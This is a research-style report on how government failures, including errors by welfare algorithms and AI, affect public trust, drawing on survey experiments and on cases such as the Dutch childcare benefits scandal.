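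*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) separated negativity bias from the effect of existing beliefs more directly, using a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Negative events had more impact than positive ones overall, as in Slovic's data. But most British people opposed such food, so negativity bias and prior opinion would both predict this result. The study therefore compared people with different attitudes. People with clearly positive or clearly negative views interpreted events in line with those views, while those in between still gave negative events more weight.

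So firm supporters have protection that undecided people lack. This resembles the worked example, where the person with middling-to-high trust lost most, though a lukewarm view of modified crops differs from a 76% belief that an agency is careful. In a welfare state, a high national average would therefore offer less protection if it consisted mostly of mild approval. The OECD counts a 6 out of 10 as moderately high trust, but many people who give that answer may be much easier to shift than the label suggests.

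Evidence from a real disaster also supports the cushion account. Eiser and White describe a British survey of attitudes to nuclear power that was sent out shortly before the Chernobyl accident and followed up with the same people afterwards. Opinion had moved against nuclear power, including a plant about 16 kilometres away, but only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well. However, supporters could easily discount the accident because it happened in another country under other managers. Danes could not discount an error at a Danish agency for that reason.

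In the Australian policing survey, people who already thought the police effective changed their minds less about effectiveness after an encounter that was better or worse than they expected. Prior trust did not soften the effect of encounters on their views about fairness or the duty to obey. High trust may therefore protect an agency more when it looks incompetent than when it looks unfair.

### The case for betrayal

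The rival account is that trust makes people more vulnerable. A claimant who expected fair treatment and did not get it has lost trust that a cynic never had, and may feel betrayed as well as disappointed.

Brockner, Tyler and Cooper-Schneider tested this in 1992 in two very different settings. In one, they measured employees' commitment to their employer before a round of layoffs, and how the attitudes and work of those who kept their jobs changed afterwards. In the other, they measured citizens' commitment to legal authorities before and after a recent encounter with them. In both settings, the most negative reactions came from people who had been highly committed and felt that the institution had treated them unfairly.

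Part of any such fall could be a statistical artefact, since people who score near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise. But highly committed people who felt fairly treated had the same room to fall and did not react as badly, so unfairness seems to matter. A more serious problem is that the researchers did not assign fair or unfair treatment at random, so someone whose loyalty had fallen for another reason might have remembered the encounter as less fair than it was. Even so, the legal study is some of the best evidence that the betrayal account applies to states, because its subjects were citizens judging public authorities.

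Research on customers supports the same idea, though it is less directly relevant. In *Customer betrayal and retaliation*, Grégoire and Fisher (2007) surveyed airline passengers who had complained to the Canadian Transportation Agency after the airline failed to fix a problem. Passengers reported how good their relationship with the airline had been before the problem, how fair the outcome and the process were, and what they did next. Grégoire and Fisher define betrayal as a customer's belief that the firm has intentionally broken the norms of their relationship. The better the relationship had been, the more strongly unfair treatment led customers to feel betrayed. Feeling betrayed led them to retaliate, for instance by abusing employees or seeking bad publicity for the firm, even when they had nothing material to gain.

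The sample makes this result hard to generalise. The Canadian agency steps in only if an airline has left a complaint unresolved for 60 days, so the data exclude loyal passengers who tolerated a delay or accepted the airline's apology. Those are the people the cushion account describes. Passengers also described the earlier relationship from memory after it had gone wrong, and an angry person may exaggerate how loyal they used to be. Grégoire and Fisher acknowledge that most earlier studies of customers found that strong relationships protect firms.

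The two accounts can both be right if they describe different points in the same dispute. People who are loyal to an institution tend to rate their dealings with it as fairer, perhaps because they are treated better or because they interpret the same treatment more kindly. So when the first debt letter arrives, the mother in Copenhagen assumes that somebody has made an honest mistake. If the agency cancels the debt when she calls, her trust has protected it from blame. If she sends her payslips and gets a second demand with a fine, that assumption becomes hard to maintain, and she may end up angrier than someone who expected nothing better. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by following the same people through both stages.

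Betrayal, on Grégoire and Fisher's definition, requires a belief that the wrong was intentional. Software that matches the wrong income record has no intentions, although people may still judge its errors differently from an official's. But if the agency ignores her appeal, people there have chosen to do so or to allow it.

The accounts also apply to different groups. Most studies of the cushion measure how people react to news about an institution, which is how nearly everyone learns of a welfare scandal. Studies of betrayal measure how people react to being treated unfairly, as the victims were. High trust should therefore soften the blow for the public but make it worse for the victims. Victims are usually a small minority, so a national survey could show only a mild fall in trust even if the agency had severely harmed them.

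Another difference between customers and claimants is that a betrayed passenger can fly with another airline, but a parent who needs child benefit cannot choose another state. Instead of leaving, claimants might express some of their anger in appeals or at elections, or keep quiet because they need the money.

### What real scandals have done to trust

People may react much less, or much more, to real news than to hypothetical news. Sometimes a scandal breaks during a survey, and researchers can then compare people interviewed before the news with those interviewed after it.

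On 31 January 2013, the Spanish newspaper *El País* published papers written by Luis Bárcenas, the treasurer of the governing Partido Popular. They indicated that the party had taken illegal contributions and paid cash bonuses to senior members. Interviewers for the European Social Survey had begun work in Spain eight days earlier. The 230 people who answered before the leak rated their trust in politicians at 2.3 out of 10 on average, and the 1,198 who answered between the leak and the end of February rated it at 1.8. After adjusting for differences between the groups in such things as age, employment and region, the fall was 0.45 points.

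The effect also seems to have faded. When the comparison includes everyone interviewed up to 12 May, the average gap shrinks to 0.32 points and is no longer statistically significant. Because that average includes people interviewed in February, the gap among those interviewed in the spring was probably even smaller. People who had voted for the Partido Popular did not react significantly less than others, which counts somewhat against the idea that trust cushions the blow.

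The Spanish case provides little direct evidence about high-trust states because its starting point, 2.3 out of 10, is very low. It also concerns politicians, whom people may forgive or forget more readily than an agency that handles their income.

van Elsas, Brosius and colleagues (2020), in *How political malpractice affects trust in EU institutions*, followed the same people over time, which allows a closer look at who changes their mind. In February 2018, the president of the European Commission promoted an ally, Martin Selmayr, twice in one day to make him the Commission's secretary-general. The Dutch press covered the promotion heavily, and a popular satirical programme attacked it. The researchers had asked a panel of Dutch people about their trust in January, and asked again in March and June. Their analysis covers 2,153 people.

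Trust fell only among people who said they were fully aware of the appointment. Controlling for trust in January, their predicted trust in the Commission in March was 3.4 on a 1-to-7 scale, compared with 3.6 for people who had never heard of the appointment. Those who had only heard something about it were no less trusting than those who had heard nothing. In June the gap between the fully aware and the unaware was still about 0.2 points, although the researchers had expected it to fade.

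People choose how much news to follow, so those fully aware of the scandal might have been losing trust in the Commission for other reasons. Controlling for earlier trust removes much of that problem but not all of it. The persistence also doesn't necessarily contradict the Spanish result, which covers everybody, including people who soon forgot the story or never read it, whereas van Elsas and colleagues tracked those who knew the details. A scandal's effect may fade from the national average while the people who followed it closely stay less trusting.

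Other scandals suggest effects of a similar size, and one suggests that they can last much longer. In December 2022, Belgian police made several arrests over allegations that members of the European Parliament, including one of its vice-presidents, had taken bribes from Qatar. French and German people interviewed in the days after the news trusted the Parliament about 0.64 points less, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those interviewed just before. Italians who first voted in 1994, after a vast corruption investigation, still had lower trust in parliament, government and civil servants more than two decades later, though their trust in other people was unaffected. People may keep what they learn about the state in early adulthood for much of their lives, so a scandal's lasting effect may depend on how old people are when they see it.

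### How far the damage spreads

For a welfare state, it also matters whether an error by one agency lowers trust in others. In the Selmayr case, van Elsas and colleagues found no significant effect on trust in the European Parliament or the Dutch parliament. People blamed the institution that had made the appointment. In Britain, news of illegal lockdown parties in Downing Street lowered trust in UK politicians but raised trust in Scottish politicians, perhaps because they looked better by comparison.

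Experiments by Eiser and White suggest the opposite. When participants read that a particular doctor had wrongly judged a situation to be safe, they trusted that doctor less, but they also trusted doctors in general somewhat less. Perhaps a loss of trust spreads among institutions that people see as the same kind and stops where they see a clear difference. If so, the way a state presents itself could affect how far the loss of trust spreads after an error. People who deal with tax, benefits and housing support through one website that uses linked registers may not much care which office made the mistake.

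### Does a failure cost more trust where government is clean?

No welfare scandal comes close to the ideal test, in which similar countries with different levels of trust experience the same failure. The stock market offers a rough parallel, because accounting frauds occur in many countries and investors' behaviour is easy to observe. After frauds came to light in high-trust markets, fewer people took part in the stock market and investors responded less to companies' earnings news. In low-trust markets, participation rose and investors responded more.

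One interpretation is that people in low-trust markets already suspected fraud, so the new information in the scandal was that somebody was catching it. The worked example left this out. A scandal becomes public only if an agency fails and an auditor, court or journalist exposes it, so the news is evidence about both the agency and whoever exposed it. Few Bulgarians trust the courts, and some who don't might think better of judges who struck down an unlawful benefit system. Most Danes already trust their courts and would learn little from the same ruling except that an agency had broken the law.

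This is some of the more direct evidence that failure does more damage where trust is high, and it comes from behaviour rather than opinion. But investors can choose whether to be exposed to fraud at all and can sell their shares quickly, while people who depend on a benefit have much less freedom to act on their loss of trust.

Surveys from 62 countries show a related pattern for social trust. People who perceive more corruption trust others less almost everywhere, and the link is considerably stronger in democracies than in autocracies, even after accounting for inequality and a country's level of corruption. This may be because people in democracies expect less corruption, so perceiving it lowers their trust more. But the link is a correlation between two opinions, and distrust may itself lead people to perceive more corruption. The finding also compares democracies with autocracies, whereas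 the question about welfare AI is mostly about differences between democracies, such as Denmark and France.

### Admitting, compensating and repairing

If failures are sometimes unavoidable, what an agency does next may matter more than how much trust it had. Eiser and White report an experiment on this, again about a nuclear plant. The managers either detected a real danger, missed one, raised a false alarm or correctly judged that all was well. In each case they were either open with the public or kept quiet, making eight events in total. On average, trust rose by 0.22 points when they were open and fell by 0.80 when they kept quiet.

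The contrast between openness and concealment was especially large for missed dangers. In one event, managers ignored signs of corrosion, which led to a toxic leak, and then admitted their mistake in a press release. Trust fell, but much less than when managers concealed a missed danger. Trust even rose when managers openly announced a false alarm.

The finding about openness probably applies to benefit agencies, but the finding about false alarms probably does not. Residents near a nuclear plant can take a false alarm as a sign that the managers are looking after them. In welfare fraud detection, a false alarm is a false positive, which treats an innocent claimant as the danger. Eiser and White expected false alarms to be much less welcome when police officers are deciding whether to shoot a suspect. They also tested only single events and noted that people may tolerate one false alarm but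 not several in a row, whereas a faulty benefit rule produces the same false alarm thousands of times.

There is less evidence on compensation. Poortinga and Pidgeon found that making biotechnology companies liable for any damage was among the particularly important conditions for maintaining trust in the regulation of genetically modified crops. That supports settling who will pay before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't show that compensation restores trust once it is lost.

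A good earlier relationship with customers can make it harder for a firm to repair trust after a failure. Bugg Holloway, Wang and Beatty (2009), in *Betrayal?*, suggest that high-quality relationships may "raise the bar" for how well a firm has to put things right, instead of protecting it. *When Your Best Customers Become Your Worst Enemies* (2014) reports that people who had complained about a firm online wanted revenge less as time passed, but wanted to avoid the firm more. If benefit claimants behave the same way, an agency could mistake a fall in complaints after a scandal for recovery, when some of the people who stopped complaining might also have stopped claiming.

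None of this evidence concerns a government apologising to people it has harmed, but the worked example can suggest what an apology would have to do to restore trust. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that 90% of careful agencies apologise after a scandal and 60% of careless ones do. A careful agency is then 1.5 times as likely to apologise, so an apology restores about as much trust as two quiet years. Suppose also that 80% of careful agencies would let outside inspectors examine all their files, but only 10% of careless ones would. Opening the files would then restore more trust than ten quiet years, and would bring the person whose trust had fallen from 0.76 to 0.24 back to 0.72.

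An apology does little in this model because a careless agency can easily make one too. Giving outsiders real power over the agency is much harder to fake. Slovic's participants seem to have reasoned similarly when they gave their highest rating to a plant that a local board could shut down.

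## Do errors by AI damage trust more than errors by officials?

Most evidence on how failures affect trust concerns mistakes by people, such as politicians, police officers and power plant managers. Several experiments have since tested whether the effect differs when software makes the mistake. People who read that a government algorithm has failed are more likely to expect the next one to fail than people who read the same story about an official. They don't consistently blame the government more, and in one experiment they blamed it less. None of these experiments measures whether the loss of trust lasts.

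### From one failed algorithm to another

The main evidence comes from *Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, which reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants in the United States. In a typical study, half the participants read that an algorithm had made a serious mistake, and the other half read the same story about "a person". They then rated how likely another state's algorithm, or another state's employee, was to get the same task wrong. One story was about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care fell from 56 to 32 hours a week after Arkansas recalculated it.

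The table shows the average ratings in five of the studies, on a scale from 1 (unlikely to make mistakes) to 7 (likely). The last column gives the gap in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Participants | Failure they read about | Algorithm | Official | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 online workers | Care hours cut in Arkansas | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| 300 people matched to the US population | Benefits miscalculated in Britain | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
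| 202 technology workers | False fraud findings in Michigan | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| 502 online workers | Unemployment benefit miscalculated in Michigan | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| 201 parents and expectant parents | Cash aid for poor families miscalculated in Michigan | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |

Longoni and colleagues call this greater generalisation "algorithmic transference". The effect is modest, at half a point to one point on a seven-point scale, but it appeared in every sample. It was about as large among technology workers as in the general population, and in the study of 502 people, scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge made no difference.

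The stories gave little detail about how the software worked. In the British one, a "poorly trained" algorithm was at fault, although Universal Credit, the benefit involved, is calculated mainly by fixed rules. So the results show how people react to the word "algorithm", and agencies that use no machine learning should expect the same reaction.

### Why people generalise, and when they stop

The proposed explanation draws on research showing that people tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Longoni and colleagues argue that people treat algorithms as an out-group, and so generalize more from one bad algorithm to other algorithms than from one bad official to other officials. In the study of 502 people, participants rated algorithms as more similar to each other than officials were (5.60 against 4.46 out of 7). Statistically, this difference accounted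 for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected mistakes. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because participants gave their view of the next algorithm before they rated similarity, and may have made the second answer fit the first.

A small model, with illustrative numbers, shows when this kind of generalising is reasonable. Let q be the chance that an agency's system is faulty, before any news about it. Let c be the chance that two agencies' systems are effectively the same, perhaps because they share a supplier or a misreading of the law. Otherwise their faults are unrelated. Once the first system turns out to be faulty,

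chance that the second is faulty = c + (1 − c)q.

Suppose each algorithm has a 20% chance of being faulty. If the correlation between faults in two algorithms is 0.1, news of a fault in one raises the chance of a fault in the other to 28%. If the correlation is 0.5, the chance rises to 60%. Someone who thinks algorithms are much alike should therefore worry more about one failure. Longoni and colleagues think Americans overestimate how alike they are, because US agencies buy from many suppliers or build their own systems. In a small country where several agencies use the same income register and the same software, the correlation may be high.

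The model also implies that one system's success should raise trust in the next. If the first system is sound, the chance that the second is faulty falls to (1 − c)q, which is 18% when c is 10% but only 10% when c is 50%. The 13 studies described only failures, so they don't show whether people trust an algorithm more after another one succeeds. If they don't, trust in algorithms has its own asymmetry, in which one system's failure affects trust in others more than its success does.

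Telling people that the systems differ removed the effect. In a study of 403 people, some read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms "share very few similarities". They rated the next algorithm at 4.64 and the next official at 4.45, which is not a significant difference. Participants who did not read this gave ratings of 5.28 and 4.39. This counts against the idea that people simply dislike algorithms, since a general dislike should have persisted despite the extra information. But the passage almost gave participants the conclusion, and an agency could honestly use it only if its systems were different.

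Human oversight also removed the effect. In a study of 304 people, participants expected an algorithm acting alone to make more mistakes (5.39) than an official (4.60). When they read that the next algorithm would make only an initial calculation and a person would make the final decision, the rating fell to 4.30. Participants weren't told how many files that person had to check in a day, so they could assume that the review was real.

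People also differ in how much they generalise. The gap between algorithms and officials was larger among participants who were more uncomfortable with new technology, and was not significant among those who were fairly comfortable with it.

### Does the failure stop people from applying?

In three further studies, Longoni and colleagues asked participants whether they would use a service in their own state if they needed it. Participants were less willing after reading about a failure by an algorithm than after reading about one by an official. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), the averages for disability benefits were 3.15 after an algorithm's failure and 2.63 after an official's. For cash aid to poor families, they were 3.97 and 2.93. On average, people who had read about a failed algorithm still leaned towards applying for both benefits, though only barely for cash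 aid. For help from a state consumer protection agency, the averages on a similar scale were 4.36 and 3.56, so people who had read about a failed algorithm leaned slightly against applying.

The largest difference was in trust. Two hundred people read that either an algorithm or a person at a Pennsylvania county's police department had failed while working to prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust Rhode Island's police department if it also used an algorithm, or a person, for the same work. Average trust in the department was 2.52 out of 7 with an algorithm and 4.02 with a person, a gap of more than one standard deviation.

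The failure may explain only part of that gap. In the study's own analysis, the expectation of further mistakes explains only 0.36 of the 1.5 points and about a quarter to a third of the gaps in willingness to apply. Some of the rest may be reluctance to have software judge child abuse or a benefit claim, which people might have felt without hearing of any failure. These studies had no control group that read about a system working well, so they can't separate that reluctance from the effect of the failure.

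### Who gets the blame?

People can expect more mistakes from software without holding anyone more responsible for them. *Algorithmic Transference* cites earlier research in which people reacted less negatively when a company's algorithm caused harm than when its staff did. If that applied to governments, a minister could escape some of the blame for a bad decision by delegating it to a computer.

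People in the Netherlands don't seem to hold public organisations less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports this finding from a preregistered survey experiment with 2,483 people there. Participants assigned the organisation more responsibility when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside firm had. Buying the software therefore gives an agency some protection from blame, even though it still chose the product and applied it to claimants.

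*The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,098 Chinese citizens answered questions about administrative errors. Participants blamed government authorities less when AI had made the decision, or helped to make it, than when a human had made it alone. They blamed the authorities more when they learned how deserving the victims were.

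The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the contrast, most obviously in the kind of wrong involved. Discrimination breaks a basic duty of the state, and people may think an agency should prevent it however it decides cases. An administrative error may look more like a technical fault, so people may excuse the agency more readily when software made the error. The wording of the questions may also matter, because someone can hold an organisation responsible for correcting a mistake without blaming it for causing one.

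National experience is another possible cause. Many Dutch people had heard for years about the childcare benefits scandal, in which officials and software both played a part, and may have learned to distrust the excuse that the computer was at fault. Chinese respondents might be reluctant to criticise the authorities in a survey. That reluctance alone would lower blame for human errors as well, but respondents might also find it safer to blame a machine. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to ask people in both countries about the same error.

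If the Dutch result holds in other democracies, using AI doesn't protect an agency from blame, and the agency still suffers from algorithmic transference. If the Chinese result holds, software errors may hurt trust differently from officials' errors. People feel betrayed only if they believe somebody meant to do wrong, so the mother in Copenhagen might be less angry about a false demand from a computer than about one from a caseworker, but more worried that the next letter will be wrong.

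### Speed, control and fairness

AI can also raise trust, at least when people hear that it works. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of how their country might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. Each participant read one description for each of the three. Some described officials doing the work and others described AI doing or supporting it with clear benefits. The rest described the same benefits and then added a serious problem:

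- The state had laid off so many staff that it could no longer manage without the AI (dependency).
- Overworked officials approved the AI's decisions without real review, and appeals went to the AI first (contestability).
- Nobody, including the agency, knew how the AI reached its decisions (opacity).

After each description, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 their trust in government and their sense that people were losing control over its decisions. The table shows how these ratings differed from those given after reading about officials.

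| Description of AI | Trust, all three areas | Trust, welfare only | Loss of control, all three areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits only | +0.51 | +0.67 | +0.36 |
| Benefits and dependency | −0.51 | −0.24 (not significant) | +1.29 |
| Benefits and contestability | −0.45 | −0.20 (not significant) | +1.22 |
| Benefits and opacity | −0.55 | −0.40 | +1.29 |

Even a favourable description of AI made people feel less in control, and describing the problems more than tripled that effect. Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success". An agency gains trust by providing faster service, so it automates more, until people notice what they can no longer check or reverse.

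The welfare results are less alarming, because only opacity lowered trust significantly below the level for officials. This is probably because the officials in the welfare story were slow. They took four to six weeks to process a standard application, longer in a recession, and sometimes misread the rules, whereas the AI often approved simple cases within 24 hours. Comparison with the favourable description of AI is the fairer test of each problem's effect, and by that measure trust in the welfare stories fell by 0.87 to 1.07 points.

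This experiment compares fast AI with slow officials, and then badly governed AI with officials who have no comparable fault, so it doesn't show that people prefer either one. Human caseworkers who rubber-stamp each other's decisions and ignore appeals might lose just as much trust. The contestability story, however, qualifies the American result on human oversight. In that story, officials also had to approve every decision, but participants who learned that the approval meant little were not reassured by it.

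*Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, by Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, describes an earlier American experiment that compared faults in government algorithms. In June 2019, the researchers surveyed 1,460 adults about software that predicts either a child's risk of abuse or a defendant's risk of missing trial. A control group read only about the software. The others also read that it was biased, lacked transparency, or replaced human contact.

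Bias lowered trust in the algorithm's decisions the most, by 1.33 points on a scale from −10 to 10. Lack of transparency lowered it by 0.84 points, and loss of human contact lowered it by 0.41, which was not statistically significant. Bias also lowered people's view of the algorithm's effect on the quality of government services by 1.58 points, about a third of a standard deviation. Liberals and conservatives started with different opinions of such software but reacted to its faults in much the same way.

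Here "trust" means trust in the algorithm's decisions, which can fall while trust in institutions stays the same. The ranking suggests that people care more about fair treatment than about whether a human handles their case, so a biased caseworker would probably do some of the same damage as a biased algorithm.

### Do people who trust the state trust its software?

People may judge government software largely by who runs it. *Algorithms in the public sector. Why context matters* (Wenzelburger, König and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,661 people in Germany about software that predicts burglaries or skin cancer. Some participants, chosen at random, saw examples in which the software caught 5% to 15% of the burglaries or cancers, and others saw examples in which it caught 85% to 95%.

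Turning a nearly useless system into one that catches nine cases in ten raised support for using the software by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. People with complete trust in the institutions responsible scored between 0.11 and 0.17 higher than people with none, after allowing for other attitudes, but few people are at either extreme. The study's figures imply that a more ordinary difference in trust, of one standard deviation, goes with about 0.03 more support, roughly the same as the gain from better performance.

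The researchers could not assign trust at random, so trust may not cause the support. Many participants hurried through the introductory text, and nobody prompted them to think about performance. The figures they saw left out false positives, though a fraud model that catches nine frauds in ten can still flag mostly honest people. Even so, if people barely notice whether software works, an agency with a good reputation can introduce a poor system without much public resistance.

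*Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) reports a more recent survey of people in the United Kingdom and Japan. In both countries, those who trusted the government were more willing to accept AI in administration, while social trust mattered less. People were fairly open to AI for routine tasks but less so for complex or discretionary decisions. Software that adds up the mother's housing support should therefore meet less resistance than software that decides whether she lives with a partner.

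It would be natural to conclude that high-trust countries welcome government AI, but they don't do so consistently. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports answers to new questions in the 2025 trust survey. People rated how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six things when using AI. These are the average shares who were confident:

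| Expected result of government AI | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep oversight and the final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where AI is used | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

On average, 35% of people were confident of none of the six and 22% were confident of five or six. Countries where more than 40% had low confidence include Iceland, Norway, Estonia, Ireland, Latvia, the Slovak Republic, the United Kingdom and Bulgaria. Unusually many people in Korea and Switzerland were positive. Yet trust in the national government is far above average in Iceland and Norway, and close to Switzerland's 62%, which the Partnership for Public Service reports as the highest in the OECD survey. Other low-confidence countries, such as the Slovak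 Republic and Bulgaria, have far less trust in government than average. The OECD does not list Denmark, Finland or Sweden at either extreme.

Within countries, people who trust the government are more optimistic about its use of AI, but this link largely disappears in comparisons between countries. One reason could be that some people are more positive about almost everything, which would link trust and optimism within a country without making the whole country optimistic. Norwegians may also expect less from AI because their public services already work well. We therefore cannot use the German and British results on individuals to predict that Nordic publics will give government AI the benefit of the doubt.

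Scepticism is also greater among some of the people who depend most on benefits. The share who were not confident of any of the six results was 37% among people with financial worries and 40% among those who felt they might face discrimination. It was 42% among people with little formal education, compared with 28% among the highly educated. An earlier OECD survey, from 2024, asked specifically about using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes. Of those asked, 40% thought it was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were unsure.

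On each of the six questions, up to a quarter of people were neutral or didn't know, so opinions could change quickly. A well-publicised failure might be the first thing many of these people learn about government AI, and algorithmic transference suggests that they would judge other agencies' systems by it too.

### What a short story can show about lasting trust

Participants in these experiments read a short text and answer questions straight away. In the British study, the median participant finished the whole survey in 6.5 minutes and had to stay on each story's page for at least 30 seconds. A newspaper reader can skip the article, soon forget it or hear the minister's reply. After the leak of the Bárcenas papers in Spain, the fall in trust seemed to fade within months. An experiment that ends after a few minutes can't show whether the effect fades or whether new revelations keep the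 scandal alive for years.

It is also unclear which government the participants were judging. Wuttke and colleagues asked people to "imagine" that their country worked as described, and then asked how far they could trust the government "in this country". In a pre-test with 301 other people, those who had read the dependency story agreed more strongly, by 1.57 points out of 7, that the government could no longer function without AI. They cannot have learned that about the real United Kingdom from a made-up story, so they were probably answering about the imagined country, and may have done the same when asked about trust.

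It is also easier to say you would not apply for a benefit than to go without the money. American parents who read about a failed algorithm said they were less likely to apply, but Dutch administrative data showed no clear general fall in take-up after a real scandal. Both findings could hold if people are put off at first but then apply because they need to pay the rent. A better test would follow claimants harmed by software and claimants harmed by officials for a year or more after the error, and record whether they kept claiming and reporting changes in their circumstances. Ideally it would include a Nordic country, since none of the experiments described here took place in one.

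Even that test would have to account for how many people an error affects, which the stories mostly leave out. They give the algorithm and the official the same mistake, so only the source of the error varies. In practice, a caseworker who misreads the housing rules may send wrong demands to a few dozen families before a colleague notices, while a wrong condition in the software can send them to every family that meets it on the same night. AI failures could therefore damage trust more simply because they reach more people, even if each person would react to a computer's mistake the same way as to an official's.

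## What did the Dutch childcare benefits scandal do to trust?

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority demanded ruinous repayments of childcare allowance from tens of thousands of families, and wrongly treated many of them as fraudsters. The scandal brought down a government. Unlike a short experiment, it can show what happens to trust over several years. Trust in parliament and politicians fell steeply in 2021 and 2022, but much of that fall reversed a surge from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and no study has isolated how much of the rest the scandal caused. Trust in judges hardly changed. The case is also weaker evidence about AI than its reputation suggests, because the ruinous demands came from a harsh reading of the law, although a machine-learning model chose some of the families.

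### How a small mistake became a huge debt

The allowance covers part of the cost of registered childcare, and parents must pay the rest. In 2003, the government gave the tax authority two years to build a system for this and other allowances. According to *The Childcare Benefit Scandal*, an exhibition text from the Dutch tax museum (Belasting & Douane Museum), the software failed, and in 2006 almost a million people waited months for their money. Politicians demanded faster payment, so the agency paid advances first and checked them afterwards, sometimes several years later.

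The law also favoured early payment. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that parents could claim for future care and that the agency paid within eight weeks, before it could check the claims. The authority describes the system as based largely on trust, meaning the state's trust in its citizens. Applicants easily made mistakes, and the software copied wrong details from one year to the next. When the agency settled the claims in 2008, it found that half of all applicants had received too much.

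The all-or-nothing rule turned these ordinary errors into disasters. If a parent failed to meet one condition in full, the agency reclaimed the whole allowance, not just the excess. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the allowance covers 90% of it. The parent should pay €1,200 herself, but pays only €1,000. Under a proportionate correction, her costs would be €11,800, her allowance would be €10,620, and she would repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule she owes €10,800, sixty times as much. If she makes the same mistake for three years, she owes €32,400.

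A parent who disputed the debt had to send evidence, often without being told which documents the agency wanted. Some parents sent the same papers several times because the agency had lost them. Letters didn't mention the right to object, and the agency took a long time to handle objections.

Parents who could not pay at once needed a payment plan, but the agency refused a personal plan to anyone it had labelled as acting with "intent or gross negligence". During some periods it applied that label automatically to any debt above a certain amount. A parent could therefore become a suspected fraud just because the all-or-nothing rule had made her debt large. The agency then took the money from her wages or her other benefits. Ms Gonçalves Tavares, a single working mother of three, received a demand for €125,000 in 2009. The childcare organisation her children had attended later turned out to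 be fraudulent, but the agency had labelled her a fraud too.

Politicians made this harsher. In 2013, the media reported that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claim allowances. The "Bulgarian fraud" involved 0.05% of all benefits paid, but after the outcry the agency took on more than 200 extra inspectors, who had to earn back their cost by finding fraud. When investigators suspected a childminding agency, they would stop the allowances of all its customers. In March 2017, the agency's own legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo saying that this was unlawful and that the parents should receive compensation, but nobody acted on it. The all-or-nothing rule ended only in October 2019, when the highest administrative court stopped upholding it.

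### What the algorithm did

Agency staff built a risk-scoring model in 2013 and used it from April of that year until November 2019. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the state secretary for finance to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, describes the model. Before each monthly payment, it gave every draft decision on childcare or rent allowance a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that the decision was wrong. It was trained on thousands of applications that caseworkers had already judged right or wrong. It used dozens of indicators, such as income, existing debts to the agency, the number of children, and the distance between home and childcare. A small personal contribution often raised the score. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2.

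Caseworkers then reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores. They made every decision themselves, without seeing the score or the reason for it. During the review, new applicants received nothing, sometimes for months, while existing recipients kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Lacking it raised the score, though never enough on its own to select someone. Staff had included it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because they had found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The agency had already dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions.

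In a second letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the state secretary disclosed that another indicator was linked to nationality. It measured how long someone had held a Dutch citizen number, as a sign of how long they had lived in the country. The letter also reported that single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the roughly 79,000 people whom the model selected and caseworkers then checked. This may be partly because people with low incomes receive the largest allowances, but the state secretary had already conceded that bias could not be ruled out.

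### How much of the harm came from the algorithm?

Critics said the model played a large role in the scandal. Amnesty International published a report titled "Xenophobic machines" in October 2021. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatised people. It also found that the agency had not corrected for bias and had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

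The benefits agency's study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), found no sign that caseworkers treated people more harshly because the model had selected them. It compared 600 childcare cases selected by the model with 600 that the agency had checked because the allowance was high. Apart from cases sampled because the parents were known victims, 146 of 500 people in the first group and 145 of 500 in the second were officially recognised as victims. Caseworkers had skipped required steps in both groups. If a parent did not fully answer a request for documents, the law required the agency to send a reminder before stopping the allowance. The agency sent this reminder in 71 of 221 such cases in the model's group and in 14 of 197 in the other.

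This is useful evidence, but being no harsher than other checks is a weak defence of the model when those checks were ruining people too. The study did not test whether the model had picked the right people. Both groups had the same mix of outcomes by design, so the study cannot show which method led to more cuts. The comparison group also wasn't fully independent of the model, because the agency had selected it with data prepared for the model.

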